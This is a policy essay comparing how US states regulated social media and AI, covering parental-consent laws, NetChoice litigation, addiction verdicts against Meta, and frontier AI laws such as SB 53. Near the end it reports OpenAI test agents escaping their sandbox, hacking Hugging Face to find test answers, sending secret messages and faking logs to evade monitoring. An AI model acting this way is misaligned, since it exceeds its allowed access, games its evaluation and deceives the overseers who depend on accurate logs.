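States were also slow to regulate social media. Facebook opened in 2004, but California didn't pass the first broad state law on how online services treat minors until September 2022, and Utah didn't pass the first laws requiring parental consent for social media accounts until March 2023. Section 230 and the First Amendment made legislating harder, but states could still have tried earlier. The social media record is therefore evidence that states can act when Congress doesn't, but not that they act quickly.

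The state laws use four main methods, and many combine several of them:

- Parental consent laws bar younger teenagers from opening accounts without a parent's permission. Ohio's, which Governor Mike DeWine signed in July 2023, applies to children under 16.
- Age-check laws make companies find out how old users are. Georgia requires platforms to verify everyone's age, adults included, while Texas puts the duty on app stores.
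- Time limits cap daily use. Virginia allows children under 16 one hour a day on social media unless a parent agrees to more.
- Design laws regulate the product itself. California's 2022 act told companies to assess risks to children before launching a service, and New York restricts algorithmic feeds for minors.

MediaPost's *NetChoice To Ask SCOTUS To Block Ohio Parental Consent Law* lists ten states with laws comparable to Ohio's: Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Nebraska, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas and Utah. With Ohio, Virginia and four states that have passed design laws (California, Maryland, New York and Vermont), at least 16 states have legislated.

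Penalties large enough to matter to a small website can be trivial for a large one. In Ohio a court can fine a platform up to $1,000 a day for the first 60 days of violations, $5,000 a day for the next 30 and $10,000 a day after that. A platform that ignored the law for 100 days would owe at most $310,000. A study that Ohio submitted in court estimated that six large platforms together earn $11 billion from advertising to American minors.

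### What the courts did

Courts have blocked many of these laws for most of their existence. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, has repeatedly challenged them under the First Amendment. It usually asks first for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement of a law while judges decide whether it is valid. A federal judge in Georgia noted in 2025 that NetChoice had challenged at least eight other states' laws and that courts had blocked nearly all of them.

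Appeals courts have been friendlier to the states. The Fifth Circuit let Mississippi enforce its law in July 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to step in the next month (The Washington Times, 2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional but that NetChoice had not met the high standard for emergency relief. In 2026, Ohio, Florida and Georgia also won appeals over their laws.

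| State | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Age checks, and parental consent under 18 | Enforceable while the case continues |
| Florida | No accounts under 14, and parental consent at 14 and 15 | Enforceable; the Eleventh Circuit threw out the injunction in October |
| Georgia | Age checks, and parental consent under 16 | The Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge on October 15 |
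| Ohio | Parental consent under 16 | Upheld on appeal in June, but still blocked while NetChoice goes to the Supreme Court |
| Virginia | One hour a day under 16 without parental consent | Blocked |
| Texas | Age checks by app stores, and parental consent under 18 for downloads and purchases | Challengers have asked the Supreme Court to halt enforcement |

Mississippi and Florida can therefore enforce their laws now. Georgia can too, unless NetChoice wins a delay like the one it got in Ohio. There, the Sixth Circuit agreed on August 17 to hold back its ruling, according to MLex's *NetChoice gets time to seek Supreme Court review* (2026). In an October court filing that previewed its petition, NetChoice called the Ohio law a restriction on "massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech".

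Virginia has had less success in court. In August, a divided Fourth Circuit refused to let the state enforce its one-hour limit on social media while it appealed, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). When the court heard the appeal in October, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere".

The disputed Texas law, SB 2420, reaches well beyond social media. In its emergency petition, the tech trade group CCIA complained that Texans would have to verify their age to download a calculator (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court urged to block Texas app store age verification law*).

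The states' victories are narrower than they look, because several depended on what NetChoice failed to prove, and a better-prepared lawsuit could still succeed. NetChoice brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a whole law instead of one use of it. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice*, a challenger has to show that a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The Eleventh Circuit found that NetChoice had not listed all of its members that the Georgia law covered, according to extracts the law professor Eugene Volokh published in Reason.

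The same court rejected NetChoice's argument that Section 230 overrides Georgia's limits on advertising to minors. It reasoned that the limits govern how a platform uses children's data to target ads and don't make the platform liable for anyone else's posts. So Section 230 leaves states some room to regulate even if Congress doesn't amend it.

In the Ohio case, the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the two judges in the majority also disagreed on the reason. Judge Eric Clay concluded that the law satisfied the First Amendment because parental consent was a "marginal burden" aimed at children's unsupervised acceptance of platforms' terms. Judge Alice Batchelder voted with him mainly because NetChoice hadn't proved enough about which services the law covered. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented and would have kept the law blocked for NetChoice's members. The Supreme Court has good cause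 to take the case because appeals courts have reached different results and judges on the same side have given different reasons.

### Whether the delay was a mistake

The argument from social media assumes that legislators should have acted sooner. Critics on the left and right dispute this. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, argues that the evidence of harm is mixed and that many of the new laws suppress lawful speech. If he is right, some of the delay was justified.

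Judge Clay relied on evidence that links social media to depression, anxiety, poor sleep and body dysmorphia (a distressing fixation on supposed flaws in one's appearance). He acknowledged that much of it shows only correlation, though he said some experiments point to social media as a cause. The correlation may arise partly because unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online. Masnick objects in Techdirt's *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling* that Clay relied on a 2023 report from the US Surgeon General that does not itself establish causation. The report also describes benefits, particularly for gay and transgender teenagers who find support online that they lack at home.

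Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also thinks the court was wrong (Calvert 2026, *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*).

The speech objection doesn't depend on this dispute over evidence. Ritz accepted that unrestricted social media harms minors and still found Ohio's law unconstitutional. He compared the law with a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011. He also doubted that the law would help much. A parent consents once, and the child then uses the same feed and features. A child whose parent refuses loses access to news, art and political debate along with everything harmful.

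Age checks raise a further problem because a platform can't identify minors without checking adults too. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the House's KIDS Act would push services toward checking driver's licenses and scanning faces, even though it doesn't explicitly require age verification. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, said the First Amendment does not let government "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech".

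These are good reasons to be slow about cutting off teenagers' access to social media, but much weaker reasons for failing to limit how platforms use teenagers' data. A ban on using a 15-year-old's browsing history to target ads at her doesn't stop her from reading or posting anything. The Senate passed such a ban in 2024 by the same 91 to 3 vote, but the House let it lapse along with KOSA. Reluctance to restrict speech can explain part of Congress's record, but its failure to limit data use looks like the kind of failure Carson describes.

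### The jury trials

While Congress argued over a duty of care, juries began to hold platforms liable under existing law. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for enabling child exploitation on its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for negligence in designing Instagram and YouTube and in failing to warn users of the dangers. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* described the case as the first of its kind to reach trial, with roughly 1,600 more pending in California.

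The plaintiffs got past Section 230 by suing over design features the companies had built themselves, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The Los Angeles judge agreed that Section 230 didn't cover those claims. Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, calls the distinction between design and content empty. He argues that if every post on Instagram were a video of paint drying, the same features would addict nobody, so the plaintiffs were really suing over content.

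Masnick's example shows that the content matters, but it doesn't show that the design is harmless. Autoplay may turn ten minutes of upsetting videos into three hours, and a jury can reasonably ask whether the company should have foreseen that. Masnick has a stronger argument about who bears the cost. The two trials lasted six and nearly seven weeks, an expense Meta can afford but a small forum can't. He also points out that New Mexico used Meta's decision to encrypt private messages as evidence against the company, although encryption protects most of its users.

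The verdicts are weak evidence that social media causes mental illness in general. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming one person, who had experienced other trauma. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

Later cases mostly ended in settlements. A Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta days before trial in July, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people. Later that month Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with a group of states (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*). The deal cut short a federal trial in which Meta's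 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was expected to testify. In October Meta settled with another teenager mid-trial.

Carson wrote in 2025 that Section 230 had made it "close to impossible" for victims of social media to seek redress. A year later that was no longer true, though Congress had not amended the provision. The change came from state officials, private plaintiffs and judges willing to read Section 230 more narrowly. Although the change took three decades, it supports the case for leaving states free to act.

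It also exposes a weakness in Carson's comparison. The Los Angeles plaintiff won under ordinary negligence law, which applies to any company. Section 230 can block that kind of lawsuit, but the 2025 moratorium would have left such general laws in force. Parents whose child died after using a chatbot could probably still have sued its maker for negligence. But a state could not have enforced a special rule requiring the company to make its chatbot respond safely to suicidal users.

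## Where the response to AI differs from the response to social media, and where it does not

States began regulating AI much sooner after it became popular than they did with social media. But early laws can still be weak, fail in court or go unused.

### Speed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Governor Polis signed Colorado's first AI act less than 18 months later, on May 17, 2024. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, and California passed its act on online services for minors 16 years later.

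ChatGPT's release is an odd starting point for Colorado's act, though, because the act mostly concerned software that scores job applicants, borrowers and tenants, which companies were using long before chatbots became popular. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down women's résumés. Illinois regulated employers' use of AI to analyze video interviews the next year. Colorado's act came five and a half years after the Reuters report.

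The figure for social media is also smaller with a different starting point. In 2013 California passed a narrow law letting minors delete their own posts. The psychologist Jean Twenge linked smartphones and social media to teenage depression in a widely read 2017 article. The Wall Street Journal published Facebook's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls in September 2021, and California acted a year later.

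| Measured from | AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Popular launch to a broad state law | 1.5 years (ChatGPT to Colorado, 2024) | 16 years (Facebook's opening to California, 2022) |
| Popular launch to an early narrow law | Illinois acted 3 years before ChatGPT | 7 years (to California, 2013) |
| Early public evidence of harm to a broad law | 5.5 years (Amazon's tool to Colorado) | 5 years (Twenge's article to California) |
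| Leaked company research to a broad law | No close equivalent | 1 year (to California, 2022) |

The two responses took about the same time when measured from early evidence of harm. This comparison is shaky because researchers still dispute how much harm social media does, and one abandoned tool is weak evidence about hiring software in general. Still, it shows that the gap between 18 months and 16 years comes largely from the choice of starting point.

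California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is better evidence that states have moved faster on AI than they did on social media. Newsom signed it more than nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The first broad social media laws followed years of complaints from parents.

Signing dates still make the states look faster than they were, because Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. A better measure would be the time until a state first uses an AI law to make a company change its conduct. California does not appear to have done that publicly under SB 53, which took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release. Congress has been no quicker than it was with social media, and has passed no general AI law four years after ChatGPT.

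### Strength

Most of the early AI laws lost their strictest duties before they took effect. Colorado dropped its duty of care, California gave up the shutdown requirement and audits of SB 1047, and New York removed its ban on deploying dangerous models. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 also became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. Newsom said it "does a little, not enough" (quoted in ARI, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

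Congress weakened its social media bills in much the same way when the House left KOSA's duty of care out of its own package. State legislatures, however, passed strict social media laws, many of which judges blocked, but mostly retreated on AI before any judge had ruled.

In 2026 some states added duties. Illinois required outside audits. Connecticut's AI act, signed in June, has required employers since October to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI contributed to the layoffs. Its rules for companion chatbots take effect in January 2027. California enacted SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organizations to check AI companies' safety claims, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

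OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill before the legislature passed it in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). One explanation is that the bill requires little of them. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, who defends state regulation, calls the cost of complying with the frontier laws "a rounding error" for such companies. Another explanation, that big companies like rules smaller rivals can't afford, fits Illinois poorly because the audit requirement applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

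The companies may also want a model for a national law, since a company that expects federal regulation has good reason to help settle the terms early. In September OpenAI backed four California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

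The endorsements suggest that neither company expects an audit to stop it from releasing a profitable model. Audits could still be useful, because an Illinois auditor's access will not depend on the company's consent. After the July breach, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, but on terms it set. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

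Social media companies have mostly fought state laws through NetChoice. Meta has supported age checks by app stores, but those put the burden on Apple and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed a law that binds them. Not all AI companies share their position, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued three states over their AI laws.

Illinois's first audits, in 2028, will be better evidence of the law's strength than the endorsements are. The law will have achieved more than voluntary reviews could if an auditor finds that a company has ignored its framework and the state then penalizes the company.

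### Survival in court

On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's 2024 act, raising six constitutional claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued that the act would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. The company also objected that the act banned algorithmic discrimination but exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

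The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department used a provision of the Civil Rights Act that lets the federal government enter equal protection cases of general public importance. It argued that the law, which is meant to prevent discrimination, would cause it, because companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until outcomes matched across demographic groups.

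No judge has ruled on these claims. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27. The order stops the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or its replacement, or opening an investigation, until after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The state scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for October 26, and the court docket showed no request from xAI by mid-November.

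The pause could therefore continue past January 1, 2027, when the new act takes effect. Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on January 4 and xAI files its request on February 1. If the court rules on June 1, the order would bar the attorney general from pursuing any violation on or before June 15. An employer that ignored the notice requirement all spring would face no penalty under the act for those violations.

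Colorado's replacement act gives xAI and the Justice Department less to attack because it has no duty of care that might push companies to adjust outcomes by race or sex. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that two months after Colorado repealed the old act, the Federal Trade Commission was still using it as a main example in its proposed statement on preemption.

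Colorado's remaining requirements are largely duties to tell people things, which courts generally treat more leniently than limits on speech. A state that restricts speech because of its content usually has to prove that it has a compelling reason and that no milder rule would work. Under an easier test that the Supreme Court set out in 1985, a rule that makes a business disclose plain facts about its product generally survives if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

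Virginia's time limit stops a 15-year-old from reading or posting after an hour unless a parent agrees to more. Incident reports under SB 53 don't restrict reading or posting, so the objection to them is that the state is making a company speak.

That objection can succeed. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked two California requirements: that platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, and that online services assess whether their designs expose children to harmful content. In both cases the court found that the state was probably making companies give opinions on contested subjects, not only facts about their products.

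A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same, since assessing catastrophic risk also takes judgment. California would have a decent answer, because the law concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not whether anyone's speech is harmful. No company appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act in court.

The closest test is another xAI lawsuit, filed in December 2025 over California's training data law. In Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". California replied that the law requires only "factual and commercial information", according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The case is now on appeal. A ruling on whether a summary of training data counts as plain fact would help show how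 SB 53 might fare.

AI laws that restrict content raise the same problem as the social media laws. Minnesota banned tools that make realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department again backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed.

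State AI laws have a better record in court than the social media laws, but mostly because judges have decided little about them. The frontier laws also seem legally safer because they mostly require companies to disclose information, which is also why critics call them weak.

### Reaction to incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents running on the models escaped the isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, and California says it lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

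OpenAI may not have had to report the breach under California's frontier law, although people might expect the law to cover such an event. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) pointed out that three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm. That left only the fourth, deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, and it was unclear whether the breach qualified. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

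The official's answer looks weaker given later evidence. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception to evade monitoring. California could still argue that the breach didn't materially increase catastrophic risk, since it injured nobody, but hundreds of agents acted outside their developer's control and attacked another company, which is some evidence of such a risk.

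Wiener has said the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He had an interest in saying so, because he wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time. SB 1047 did count a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that point under SB 1047 too. The bill's yearly outside audits would have been a clearer gain.

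*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. Its supporters can therefore fairly say that penalties are the wrong measure of its success. But the law did not require a report on the most serious incident of its first year, and the state learned the details from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and from researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the reporting rule, according to Mission Local.

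An earlier complaint concerned the law's other main requirement, that companies follow their own frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. California has announced no penalties under SB 53, for this release or anything else. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

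The lack of known incident reports is weaker evidence, because companies file them confidentially. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names. If the summary shows no reports for a year in which several companies disclosed serious incidents, the definition of a critical safety incident is probably too narrow.

State attorneys general responded to the breach mainly with older, general laws. Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI on August 3. Alabama followed with a subpoena under its consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California served a subpoena at the end of September.

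California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company's agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes.

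Eight other attorneys general had sued OpenAI on October 14 over harm to users, not over the hacking. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida had filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI in June, also over harm to users.

Like the social media cases, these lawsuits rely on general law, but states filed them sooner. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, two years after its internal research leaked. California sued OpenAI four months after the breach.

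Many of the other responses created no new duties for AI companies:

| Response in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Call for an industry safety pact by lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois, September 4 | None |
| Newsom's executive order, September 18 | Tells state agencies to recommend new safety plans |
| White House accord, September 29 | Voluntary for companies |
| Subpoenas from Alabama and California, August and September | Binding demands for information under existing law |
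| California's lawsuit, November 16 | Relies on existing law; no ruling yet |

Wiener and Bores, who sponsored the California and New York frontier laws, were among the three lawmakers who called for a voluntary pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Newsom's order could eventually lead to stricter rules. Mills expects the agencies to recommend outside evaluators and mandatory reports of "loss-of-control incidents", which would address the gap the breach exposed. But the legislature would probably have to pass a law to require them, because SB 53 itself defines which incidents must be reported.

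The White House accord has the earliest deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

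If the companies keep to that date, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires audits. A company that misses the deadline would not break any AI law, but a regulator could treat the broken public promise as deception. California is already suing OpenAI on a similar theory, alleging that the company falsely told the public it kept its tests under strict control.
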